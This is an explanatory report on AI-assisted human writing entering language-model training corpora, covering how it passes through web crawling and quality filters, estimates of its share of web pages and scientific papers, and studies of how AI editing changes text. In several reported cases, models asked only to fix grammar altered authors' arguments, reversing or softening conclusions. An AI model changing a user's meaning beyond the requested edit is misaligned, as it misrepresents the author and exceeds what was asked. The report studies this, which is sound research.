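# AI-assisted human writing as hidden synthetic data in AI training corpora

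## What is AI-assisted human text, and how does it get into training data?

AI-assisted text is text that a person publishes as their own after an AI system has helped to edit, draft or plan it. Examples include a travel blog polished with ChatGPT and a newspaper column whose author asked a chatbot for counterarguments and then wrote every sentence alone. Much of this text ends up on public web pages. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots, collect those pages and train new models on them, usually without any label showing where an earlier model helped.

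Training begins with pretraining. Developers split a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that could follow a given run of tokens. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over every position t in the corpus. The formula has no term for who wrote the text, so pretraining includes no record that a chatbot helped write a page unless the page itself says so.

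Most of the text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a non-profit, regularly copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away, and developers add Wikipedia, scientific papers, forum threads and computer code. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes how these collections grew from hundreds of gigabytes in C4 and The Pile to trillions of tokens in the later FineWeb and DCLM, which cover most of the web that a crawler can reach. Little new web text is left to add, so developers now put more effort into choosing the best of what they have.

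Synthetic data is training data that a model produced. Developers make a lot of it on purpose. *Recycling the Web* (2025), for example, describes a method that prompts a language model to write improved versions of pages rejected by a quality filter. The term also covers model output that a crawler collects unnoticed. AI-assisted text fits this second category only partly, because a model supplied some of the words or ideas and the named author supplied the rest. Research on model collapse, the loss of quality and variety when models train on model output over successive generations, has mostly dealt with the simpler case of text written entirely by models.

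### Four grades of help

People get roughly four kinds of writing help from AI: proofreading, rewriting, drafting, and help with ideas. These differ mainly in how much of the final wording comes from the model.

In proofreading, a person uses a model to correct mistakes in a finished text. The model fixes punctuation and spelling and changes an occasional word. The edit ratio is the share of a text's words that change in editing, from 0 for an untouched text to 1 for a fully replaced one. Proofreading should keep this ratio near 0 and leave little trace except an absence of errors.

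Models asked to correct grammar sometimes change the meaning too. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three commercial models revise student essays about self-driving cars under various instructions. The essays were written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One student had argued that since the perks did not outweigh the cons, "perhaps America is not ready". Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, removed "perhaps" and reversed the reasoning, so that America was not ready because the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

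Rewriting also starts from the person's own draft, but the request is broader, such as to make the text clearer, shorter or more professional. The facts and opinions are still mostly the person's, but more of the phrasing is the model's, which shows in the word choice, sentence length and transitions between sentences. Translation is an extreme version, because every word of the result may come from the model even though the person decided everything the text asserts. Proofread and rewritten texts together make up AI-edited text.

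In drafting, the model writes first, from a person's instruction or notes, and the person then revises the text, sometimes only slightly. *Product vs. Process* (2025), a study of how students of English as a foreign language edit AI-generated text, collected 39 compositions. The median share of AI-generated text was 89.5%, and the median number of places where a student inserted their own words was five. At that level, the text is hard to distinguish in principle from AI-generated text, meaning text whose wording comes wholly or almost wholly from a model. One student made 34 such insertions, so the label "drafted with AI" can cover very different amounts of human revision.

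A model can help with ideas or framing by suggesting a topic, an angle, an order of argument or an objection to answer, while the person writes every word. The model then influences which points the text includes and leaves out, but not the wording, so a reader or detector with only the finished text cannot identify any phrase as the model's.

People mix these grades freely. In a trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, 55 participants could use a chatbot however they liked while writing an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers classed 28 of them as light users, who had generated less than 40% of their text with the model, and 12 participants refused to have it write any of the essay. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports that, of the 357 requests 100 people made during a story-writing task, 38% were for editing such as condensing or restructuring,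 30% for drafts, 14% for opinions or help with the story, and only 3% for spelling or grammar, the mildest kind of help. Paid participants writing a story for researchers are not typical authors, so these shares may not hold for other writing.

### One paragraph's route into a corpus

An invented example shows where the record of this help goes missing. Colin, a retired plumber with a small website, drafts this:

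> Radiator cold at the bottom and hot up top, thats sludge not air. Everyone goes for the bleed key first, I did too for years. You want to take it off the wall and run a hose through it in the garden, and wear old trousers because the stuff that comes out is black as your hat and it doesnt wash out.

He pastes it into a chatbot and asks it to fix the spelling and make it read better. He accepts the result, except that he changes "old clothes" back to "old trousers":

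> If your radiator is hot at the top but cold at the bottom, the cause is usually sludge rather than trapped air. Bleeding the radiator, which many people try first, won't fix this. It needs to come off the wall and be flushed with a garden hose. Old trousers are best for the job because the sludge is black and can stain permanently.

Of Colin's 62 words, 24 survive in their original order, which gives an edit ratio of about 0.6. The advice is still his, but the edit removed his mentions of the hat and of the years he spent reaching for the wrong tool. His flat statement that the trouble is sludge has become "usually sludge".

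Colin copies the new version into his website and publishes it under his name. Copying and pasting transfers only the words, so the published page has no record of the AI's help. The chat, which includes his draft, stays in his account with the AI company. The page's only provenance (the record of who or what produced a text and how) is Colin's byline, which is true but incomplete.

Some weeks later a crawler saves the page along with its address and the time of the visit. Software then strips out menus, adverts and footers to leave the main text. If Colin had put "edited with AI" at the foot of the page, this step might well have removed the notice. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), a project on cleaning web data, defines high-quality data as human-written, continuous English text from a page's main content, and Colin's post appears to fit that definition.

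The next step, deduplication, removes pages or passages that repeat others. C4, for example, applied it to windows of three lines. Suppose Colin had posted his raw draft on a plumbing forum the week before. The two versions share no complete sentence, so a rule that looks for matching lines would keep both in the corpus, where they would look like two plumbers independently agreeing about sludge.

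The page then goes through a quality filter. Early filters were lists of rules, such as C4's exclusion of pages with "bad words", but many current ones are classifiers. In one common design, a large language model rates a sample of pages for educational value, developers train a much smaller model to predict those ratings, and the smaller model scores the whole collection. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French models, notes that quality classifiers selected training data for the open models OLMo 1 and OLMo 2, and says such filtering is becoming standard.

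There is decent evidence that a filter of this kind can give polished text higher scores. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) uses the classifier from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value, to compare web pages with versions rephrased in the style of Wikipedia. The rephrased versions scored higher in all 26 subject domains. Human annotators following the same instructions as the language model gave scores 0.77 points lower on average, although the pages they scored came from those where rephrasing had changed the score most. Colin's edited paragraph reads somewhat more like an encyclopaedia than his draft does, so it would plausibly score higher. The size of the difference is a guess, since rewriting a page to sound like Wikipedia changes it more than the edits most people ask a chatbot to make.

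Filtering can remove more machine text than human text. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put human and machine-written YouTube comments through a pipeline modelled on those used in industry. They joined the comments into longer documents, removed duplicates, checked readability, and filtered on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. They then removed documents that were too close in meaning and scored the rest for quality. The human comments, all from 2018 and 2019, were among the sets that kept the most data. The only machine-written set that did as well was the most varied one, which combined many models and gave each a different aspect of the video to write about. Tripto and colleagues credit variety for this, but also note that standard filters favour structured, knowledge-rich text over social chatter. The two results are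 consistent if a filter favours the tidier of two versions of a page, while the pipeline as a whole penalises text that is too similar to the rest.

Colin's paragraph passes and enters the corpus as a few dozen tokens, perhaps with a web address, a date and a score. The chatbot rewrote it much as the method in *Recycling the Web* rewrites discarded pages. A developer who recycles pages has both versions and knows which is which, so they can label the new ones, limit their share or leave them out. But the developer has only one version of Colin's page and no reason to suspect there was another.

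### How much chatbot use is editing?

Colin's request was ordinary. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the best-known usage study, automatically classified a representative sample of conversations up to July 2025. Writing was one of the three most common topics and the most common at work. About two-thirds of writing requests were for changes to text the user had supplied, and one-third were for something new, according to a summary of the study in the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The two-thirds includes translation and critique as well as the kind of editing Colin wanted, and after a critique the person may do the rewriting unaided. Writing's share of all messages fell from 36% to 24% over the period, as more people used ChatGPT to look things up.

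Figures from office software suggest the opposite. Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Enterprise*, sampled 175,274 prompts that people sent to Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat in one week of February 2026, and almost a quarter of them were for editing text. Between June and September 2025, the share for "content refinement", the category that includes editing, had risen from under 22% to 28.5%, while the share for generating new content stayed level. Refinement was more common than generation in jobs that consist of writing for the public. It made up 31% of prompts from people in content creation and journalism, against 11% for generation, and 35% against 15% in marketing and advertising.

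Anthropic (2026) found that when people used its Claude chatbot or the related Cowork tool to produce a blog post or article, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth. Claude's replies were generally written about one school year above the reading level of the user's prompt, but there was no gap for blog posts. Anthropic suggests this may be because those prompts already contain draft language or source material, which sounds like people revising their own text. In Claude Code, a tool for programmers, the median session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt, so the same kind of article can involve very different amounts of human work.

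Surveys show how many people are involved better than these request logs do. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a US poll from April, 24% of respondents had used AI to draft or proofread written content and 29% to generate creative ideas. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 32% of American workers in March had used it on the job to write communications, documentation or instructions, and the same share had used it to generate ideas. Getting ideas from a model, which leaves no trace in the wording, is therefore at least as common as getting words from one.

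None of these figures measures how much of the public web was written with a chatbot's help. Most of what people edit with a chatbot is probably email and internal paperwork that crawlers can't reach. But OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of ChatGPT users above one billion, with writing still among the leading uses, so even if only a small fraction of this writing is published, it would be a lot of text.

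Two claims about that text need testing. The first is that developers cannot filter it out, because the page carries no label and the words are partly human. This is already disputed, since *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI-edited text can be distinguished from both human writing and AI-generated text. The second is that training on it gives later models an inaccurate picture of people. In Colin's page, a model would find a retired plumber who writes "can stain permanently" and is not quite sure about the sludge. One such page does no harm, but millions might if their authors have all shifted in the same direction.

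## How much newly published text has been AI-assisted?

Estimates of how much of the web is AI-assisted range from a tenth to a third of all English pages, and from a third to a half of new ones. The latest estimate for biomedical papers is almost nine in ten. The figures vary widely partly because some studies count pages while others count sites, articles or papers, and some include only new text while others include everything online. Most studies put AI-generated and AI-edited text in one category, and none can measure how often writers got help with ideas from AI.

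### Old pages and new ones

A web crawl collects what is online at a given moment, including pages from long before ChatGPT, so AI-assisted text makes up a smaller share of a crawl than of recent writing.

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), reports significant signs of AI writing or editing in 10% of pages in its July 2026 sample, and in 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The team drew 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran all 490,000 through Open Pangram, Pangram's free detector, which scores a text from 0 (human) to 1 (fully AI-generated), and counted any page that scored 0.2 or more as showing significant signs of AI use.

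The two percentages are compatible if most of the crawl is old. For example, if the detector flags 35% of pages newer than ChatGPT and 1% of older ones, the total comes to 10% when the newer pages are about a quarter of the crawl. That share is hard to check because only 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code, and Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random subset. Blogs and news articles usually have dates, while shop listings and company home pages often don't, so the 35% may describe some kinds of new pages much better than others.

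The detector flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021 and 2022, when hardly anyone had a chatbot to write with. Nearly all of those flags must be false positives, and the later results probably include a similar share. That error is small compared with the 9.4% of .com pages and 4.6% of .org pages flagged in the 2026 samples, but large compared with the results for universities and government. The flagged share of .edu pages rose from about 0.5% before ChatGPT to 1.0% in 2026, and the 0.76% for .gov is only five pages out of 669.

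Bestvater and colleagues also counted some habits of AI writing without using a detector. On pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes became about twice as frequent between the 2023 and 2026 samples, and commas before the "and" of a list rose by 63%. The frequency of a set of typical AI words, such as "delve" and "tapestry", more than doubled. Nearly all of that rise came by early 2024, and their frequency then stayed roughly level while the AI share the detector found on .com pages more than doubled again. Newer models may use those words less, or people may have learned to delete them.

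### Two answers from one archive

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure from the same archive. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. After correcting for detector errors, they estimated that 24% of pages in the last snapshot, from August 2026, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. Among English pages, the estimate was 32.8%, more than three times the Pew figure from a month earlier, although both teams used Open Pangram.

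The correction matters because a detector misses some AI text as well as flagging some human text. In its simplest form it is:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

Visokay and colleagues estimated the false positive rate from crawls before 2022 and the detection rate from collections of texts of known origin. They allowed both rates to vary with language and type of page. The detector caught 72% of fully AI-generated English text on a benchmark that Pangram had not used for training. With that rate and a 1% false positive rate, the formula raises Pew's 10% to about 13%, so detector error explains little of the gap.

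Most of the remaining difference probably comes from what each team counted. Visokay and colleagues kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text and removed the menus, while Pew used Common Crawl's ready-made text files, which include them. Visokay and colleagues also seem to have used a lower detection threshold. It flagged 4.5% of English pages from before 2022, compared with about 1% for Pew. A lower threshold would catch more pages lightly edited with AI, but also wrongly flag more pages written without it. About a tenth of English pages is therefore a cautious minimum. A third is possible, but that estimate depends on a statistical model having correctly removed many false positives.

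The larger study better shows where the AI text is. The 99% of domains with the weakest links from the rest of the web hold about 70% of pages and account for 79% of the growth since December 2021. They include the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service, and would include Colin's plumbing site. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group, compared with 11.6% of pages on the few hundred most central domains. The pattern across address types resembles Pew's, with 29.5% for .com and about 6% for both .edu and .gov.

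Pages of 300 words or more were about twice as likely to contain AI text as pages under 150 words (30.2% against 15.2%). If this difference is real, AI text makes up a larger share of a crawl's tokens than of its pages. Some of the difference may be an artefact, because detectors do worse on short texts and the model used the same detection rate for every length.

The estimate for pages with no English was 17.0%. It is much less certain because Open Pangram detected only 36% of the AI-generated text in the multilingual benchmark, and none of the test texts were in French, Spanish or Japanese.

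### New websites

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* that about 35% of new websites were AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025, up from roughly zero before ChatGPT. They took 33 monthly samples between August 2022 and May 2025 from the Internet Archive, which stores dated copies of web pages. They aimed for 10,000 addresses a month, with no more than one from any site. For each address, they found the oldest copy and ran its longest paragraph through Pangram v3, a commercial AI-text detector, if the paragraph was in English and had at least 100 words.

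This happens to equal Pew's figure for dated pages, but Pew's covers more than three and a half years of publishing, up to July 2026. If AI use kept rising after May 2025, the figure for new sites in mid-2026 would be well above 35%. Search Engine Journal reports an estimate from Graphite, a search-marketing firm, that 49.9% of new English-language articles in the first quarter of 2026 were primarily AI-generated. According to Visokay and colleagues, Graphite's share had been almost flat for a year by then. Their own estimate of the AI share of the existing stock has grown faster since January 2025, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 before. If the AI share of new pages were flat, its share of the stock would normally grow more slowly. Both estimates could be right if other kinds of page are catching up with articles, or if people are publishing more pages than before.

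Pangram v3 distinguishes AI-generated from AI-assisted text, so Dolezal and colleagues could plot fully generated sites separately. The paper gives no numbers for that curve, but a news story about the paper, *Dead Internet Theory Is 17% of the Way to Becoming Reality*, reports that 17.6% of new websites in May 2025 were fully generated, out of 35.3% flagged as either generated or assisted. On those figures, about half of the flagged sites still had some human writing. The split is less reliable than the total because the team tested the detector only on fully human and fully AI-generated texts, using 20 of each per length band.

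All three web studies depend on Pangram. Pew compared Open Pangram with the company's commercial Pangram 3.3 on 62,370 pages and found that they agreed on 96%, but Pew had chosen the 0.2 threshold to bring the two detectors' results close together. Visokay and colleagues added Binoculars, an academic detector that judges how predictable a text is to language models. They estimated that on real web pages Binoculars was about as likely to flag a human page as an AI one, so it added very little. If Pangram's detectors mistake some kind of human writing for AI, all three totals are too high.

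Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4, a newer commercial version of the detector, on 20,100 pages from before 2022, and it flagged two. This suggests that false positives are rare, but the test can't account for people who have begun to write more like chatbots since then.

Dolezal and colleagues also tested six common fears about AI text. For each, they calculated a monthly measure and checked whether it rose or fell with the amount of AI text in that month's sample.

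| Feared effect of more AI text | Monthly measure | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas become more alike | Average similarity in meaning between pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Writing becomes more cheerful | Share of pages with a positive tone | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| Factual errors become more common | Share of claims that human fact-checkers refuted | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Pages cite fewer outside sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
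| Text becomes longer and emptier | How far a file-compression program shrinks the text | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Individual styles disappear | Overlap in three-character sequences | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Only similarity of meaning and positive tone had a statistically significant link with AI text. AI-generated and AI-assisted sites were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other sites were, and their average positive sentiment score was about twice as high (0.70 versus 0.34).

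These correlations don't show that AI made anyone's writing blander or more positive. AI text is most common on commercial sites, which tend to be cheerful anyway. If more of the new sites in later samples were commercial, similarity and positive tone would rise with the AI share even if AI had no effect on the writing. Experiments that compare the same text edited with and without AI avoid this problem.

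The four other results are weak evidence that nothing changed. With 33 monthly samples, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant, so the tests could easily miss a modest effect. The style measure is also crude, because it only compares which three-character sequences occur in the first 2,000 characters of two pages. Two plumbers' pages will share sequences from common words like "the" and topic words like "radiator", even if their styles are quite different. The test therefore neither confirms nor refutes the view that individual styles are disappearing, which 83% of US adults in a survey for the same paper leaned towards agreeing with.

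### Estimating a share without judging single texts

Researchers can also estimate AI use across a whole collection without deciding which texts had help. Weixin Liang and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2024 and applied it to peer reviews for AI conferences. They treated the collection as a mixture of human and AI-modified text. If α is the AI-modified share, the frequency of any word should be:

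observed frequency = (1 − α) × frequency in human text + α × frequency in AI-modified text

Suppose a word occurs in 1% of human texts, 8% of AI-modified texts and 2.4% of the whole collection. If α is the AI-modified share of the collection, then 2.4 = (1 − α) × 1 + α × 8, so α = 0.2. This is the same formula used to correct for detector errors, with the word replacing the detector's flag. The actual method uses many adjectives at once and finds the α that makes the observed pattern most likely, as Elazar and Antoniak explain in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026).

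An estimate of α = 0.2 means that a fifth of the texts had AI help only if the AI-assisted texts resemble the reference sample, which researchers produce by having a model write or substantially revise text. Suppose people ask only for light edits, and these raise the word's frequency to 3% instead of 8%. If 70% of the texts had such help, the word's frequency in the collection would be 2.4% (0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 3%), and the formula would still give α = 0.2.

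For lightly edited text, α is best understood as an index of how far the vocabulary has moved towards the reference sample, not as the share of words that came from a model. A chatbot can insert "crucial" twice and leave the rest of a page unchanged, or replace most of the words without using any typical AI vocabulary. Colin's edited paragraph, for example, contains neither "crucial" nor "delve".

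Estimates of AI use depend heavily on the AI text chosen as a reference sample. Two teams studied computer-science abstracts from early 2024 on arXiv, a server for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, and estimated AI use at 35% and 18%. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, attribute the difference to the prompts and models that the teams used to generate their reference samples.

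Studies of excess vocabulary need no reference sample, because they project a word's frequency from its trend before ChatGPT and attribute any excess to AI. In December 2025, for example, the word "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts, compared with the 33% projected from the earlier trend. The 17-point gap is a minimum for the share of abstracts with AI help. It would equal the true share only if every AI-assisted abstract contained "these" and none of them would have contained it without AI.

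Holzwarth and colleagues tightened this minimum in two steps. First, they divided the gap by 67%, because about a third of the AI-assisted abstracts would presumably have contained "these" anyway. This gives 25%. Then they counted the papers that contained at least one word from a large set. With a large enough set, nearly every AI-assisted paper contains one, so the minimum comes close to the true share. In simulations the result was within two percentage points of the true share, but the simulations kept human vocabulary fixed.

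### Papers, peer reviews, news and Wikipedia

Scientific papers, which developers value as training data, have the highest estimates of AI assistance of any source. Holzwarth and colleagues applied their method to 1.2 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. They estimated that 89% of papers from December 2025 had some AI help, up from 52% for 2024 as a whole. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, reviewed earlier studies and settled on a much lower figure for 2024, around 10% of papers or perhaps slightly more. Most of that difference comes from the method, because several of the earlier studies reported the unadjusted gap in word frequency, which gives only a minimum.

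The 89% is a share of papers, and a paper counts in full even if a chatbot polished only one paragraph. Estimates from shorter passages better indicate how much of the text is AI-assisted. For random 255-word extracts from December 2025, the estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections. For 2025 as a whole, the estimate was 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries and 72% for the rest, which suggests that many authors use AI to correct their English.

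These results could be too high if scientists have started using the marker words in their own writing. In the country comparison, at least one of a fixed set of words appeared in 83% of papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025, which led to the published estimate of 68%. If scientists' own habits had raised the 83% to 88% by 2025, the estimate would fall to about 58%. That is still a majority, and it fits with a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which more than 70% of respondents said they used AI for writing assistance.

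Elazar and Antoniak applied two methods to the titles and abstracts of arXiv papers. For ordinary computer-science papers from 2025, the mixture estimate was 18.9% and Pangram flagged 23.3%. For review and position papers, the results were 28.2% and 43.3%. The methods work very differently, but both indicate that AI use is common, and more common in review and position papers.

The methods agree less well about the amount. The mixture method found AI text in 13.1% of review papers from 2020 to 2022, although ChatGPT could not have written any of it, except perhaps in the last few weeks of 2022. Elazar and Antoniak subtracted this error from the later results. Pangram had no false positives on the older papers.

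Evidence on peer reviews is older. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) cites an estimate by Liang and colleagues that AI had substantially modified 16.9% of the sentences in reviews for EMNLP 2023, a conference on language technology. Those reviewers wrote within a year of ChatGPT's release, so the figure is weak evidence of how much reviewers use AI now.

In the summer of 2025, AI use was less common in newspapers than in research papers. According to Visokay and colleagues, Jenna Russell and colleagues checked 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers and found signs of AI use in roughly 9%, mostly at small local outlets. The audit's title describes this use as "rarely disclosed", so a crawler would usually find only the journalist's byline. Several of the researchers also wrote the technical report on Pangram 4, so this is another result from the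 same small group.

Visokay and colleagues offer only a group average for Wikipedia. In August 2026, 11.6% of pages on the few hundred most central domains contained AI text. That group includes Wikipedia's parent organisation, Wikimedia, along with Yahoo and WordPress.org, so Wikipedia's own share could be well above or below 11.6%.

For scientific papers, at least, AI editing seems to be much more common than AI drafting. In a *Nature* survey of 5,229 researchers, included in Holzwarth and colleagues' overview, 28% had used AI to edit a paper and 8% had used it to write a first draft. A developer who adds recent papers to a corpus to raise its quality will therefore collect a lot of text that scientists drafted themselves and then edited with AI.

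## What does AI editing change in a person's text?

AI editing usually keeps a text's subject and facts, replaces much of its wording, and makes it more formal and less personal. Researchers disagree about whether it also changes what the author meant. In 2026 one team reported that models alter people's arguments, while another reported that the meaning stayed almost the same. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams used different texts and instructions, and the usual measure of meaning barely changes when a conclusion is reversed.

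### Essays about money

In the trial by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 American native English speakers wrote essays on money and happiness. They were randomly assigned to have access to a chatbot or to write alone, as 45 of them did. Another model, GPT-4o, classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The essays of heavy users, who had generated at least 40% of their text with the chatbot, were 68.9% more likely to be neutral than those of people without one. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, the figure for heavy users would be about 51%.

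The study randomly assigned who had a chatbot, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no firm view on money may have been more willing to let a model write for them, in which case some of these essays would have been neutral anyway. Comparing everyone who had a chatbot with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem, but the 68.9% figure leaves out the light users.

The published transcripts also make it hard to tell whether the neutrality came from the participants or the chatbot. The paper presents one essay as neutral, but the participant had told the chatbot to argue that people need some money for basic needs but that money alone can't bring true happiness. The chatbot, in turn, had just offered a list of ideas for the essay that included a very similar one.

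Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than the control group rated theirs, but were about as satisfied with them. Their essays had half as many pronouns and a third more adjectives, and relied more on statistics and expert opinion.

Light users' essays resembled the unaided ones in self-ratings and overall content. Abdulhai and colleagues take this as evidence that some ways of using a model do not distort writing, but the transcripts show that light use can still have an effect. One light user asked how money leads to happiness, and the chatbot's headings on basic needs, experiences and freedom became the outline of the essay. Another pasted in a draft that mentioned "laughing at a great joke with family". The participant used the chatbot's suggested sentence about spending time with loved ones and witnessing breathtaking moments, and the joke no longer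 appeared in the essay.

### Eighty-six essays and three models

To study editing separately from drafting, Abdulhai and colleagues used the student essays about self-driving cars, 86 in all. Each student had received comments from an expert and then revised the essay. The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with five kinds of instruction:

- revise the essay generally
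- make a "minimal" edit
- revise for grammar
- treat the text as an opening paragraph and finish the essay
- expand on its ideas

They then compared the models' versions with the students' own revisions using embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers that work as coordinates, placing texts with similar content close together. The researchers reduced these coordinates to a two-dimensional map and drew an arrow from each draft to its revised version. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions. The models' arrows were mostly longer and pointed the same way, and many ended in a part of the map that contained no human essays.

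The map is good evidence that the three models change every essay in a similar way, but it can't show what the change is and may exaggerate its importance. The map uses principal component analysis, which picks out the directions in which the points differ most. If all the models shift all the essays in the same direction, that direction is likely to become one of the map's two axes, while many smaller differences between the essays disappear.

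Word counts show more clearly what the models changed. In general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%, while the students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models also used more emotional language, with positive words up by 37% to 54% and negative words up by 24% to 38%. Embeddings respond to style as well as content, so this shared style probably explains some of the shared direction, and the arrows could be roughly parallel even if every student's argument had survived intact.

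### Do grammar corrections change the argument?

The paper's detailed results support a weaker version of its most striking claim, that models substantially change a text's meaning even when asked only to correct grammar.

Without the expert's comments, grammar edits moved the essays by an average of 0.010 to 0.013 on one of the maps. With the comments, edits by Gemini and GPT-5 mini moved them about three times as far, by 0.033 and 0.042. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so they conflicted with the request to fix the grammar. The models may have changed the argument because the expert's comments asked them to.

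The "minimal" edit was effectively a request for a complete rewrite, because the prompt told the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. On a map made with a different embedding model, and without expert comments, this instruction moved essays by 0.347 with Gemini and 0.240 with GPT-5 mini, while the grammar instruction moved them by 0.039 and 0.051. A person who asks only for a grammar check will therefore probably get back something close to their own text.

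A small average shift can hide a change that matters to the author. One student concluded that self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help", and kept that sentence when revising. GPT-5 mini's grammar edit softened the claim by adding "likely" and "in the near term", and added a recommendation to continue well-regulated testing. Its "minimal" edit replaced the conclusion with a statement that the cars "present serious trade-offs".

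People change their arguments when they revise, too. Another student's first draft listed arguments on both sides and ended with the student wary of self-driving cars and unwilling to buy one. The student's own revision moved towards opposition, saying "I believe that we should not popularize self-driven cars". GPT-5 mini's general revision of the same draft moved towards cautious approval, supporting "continued development and careful integration" of the technology. If many authors let a model revise for them, the model's changes could matter more than the authors' own, because they could push all the texts in the same direction.

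Abdulhai and colleagues also studied 18,000 peer reviews of 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Each paper had one review by a person and one that Pangram classified as fully AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews gave slightly higher scores on average than the human reviews (4.43 against 4.13). They listed lack of clarity among a paper's main weaknesses less than half as often, and poor scalability about twice as often. Differences between papers can't explain these results, because both groups of reviews covered the same papers. But reviewers who let a model write their review may already have been more lenient or more hurried, which could explain the results.

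### Less variation between writers

The evidence that meaning survives AI editing comes from *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in August 2026. In one experiment, AI rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts, all from before ChatGPT, and the variation in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%. Nature Asia, in its press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026), attributes this drop to an analysis of more than 880,000 texts, but most of those were stories, news articles and abstracts that the researchers used to track changes in published writing over time.

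In the experiment, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B rewrote each text under different instructions, such as to rephrase it or make it clearer. Sourati and colleagues then gave every text a complexity score, the average of five measures. Four describe vocabulary, for example the share of words that occur only once, and the fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words in a sentence. To see how widely the texts differed from one another, the researchers compared the variance of these scores before and after rewriting.

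In the main results, the variance fell by a statistically significant amount in ten of the twelve combinations of model, instruction and type of text. The largest fall was from 0.0091 to 0.0045, for Reddit stories that Llama 3 had rephrased. In one of the other two combinations, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of arXiv abstracts, the variance rose from 0.0090 to 0.0111. AI rewriting therefore often, but not always, makes texts by different people more alike, an effect called homogenisation. The experiment provides little evidence about light proofreading, because its grammar prompt included a request for a rewrite with "other revisions that are necessary".

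Rewriting also removed some clues about the author. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict people's traits from texts such as student essays, Facebook posts and speeches in the US Congress. The classifiers scored about six percentage points lower on average on the rewritten versions. For example, their score for predicting the gender of members of Congress fell from 0.69 to 0.62, where random guessing would give about 0.50. They also more often mistook authors for men or Democrats, and judged them to be older and less empathetic than they were.

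The paper goes further and says that many known links between words and traits were "washed away", but some of these links hardly changed. For example, the correlation between extraversion and the use of pronouns fell from 0.064 to 0.055, which took it from just statistically significant to just not significant. Other links weakened a lot. In the original speeches, women used more negative emotion words than men, and rewriting removed almost two-thirds of that difference.

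### Did the meaning survive?

Sourati and colleagues also measured how similar in meaning each text was to its rewritten version, and 87% of the scores were above 0.95 out of 1. This seems to contradict Abdulhai and colleagues' findings, but the two studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Abdulhai and colleagues | Sourati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Student essays for or against self-driving cars | Stories, abstracts, news, personal essays, speeches and Facebook posts |
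| Models | GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku | GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Llama 3 70B |
| Instructions | Revise, complete or expand, often with an expert's comments | Rephrase or polish, in some cases "without changing its meaning" |
| Measure of meaning | How far, and in which direction, each essay moved on a map | How similar each text was to its rewritten version |
| Comparison with people | The students' own revisions | Four of the researchers rated 20 pairs of texts |

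The numbers themselves can be compatible. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. If both embeddings have length 1, the distance between them is:

distance = √(2 × (1 − similarity))

A similarity of 0.95 therefore corresponds to a distance of about 0.32. Most of the shifts that Abdulhai and colleagues describe as large are between 0.2 and 0.4. The figures are not directly comparable, because the teams used different embedding models and a flat map shortens distances. But the same edit could easily count as a large shift in one study and high similarity in the other.

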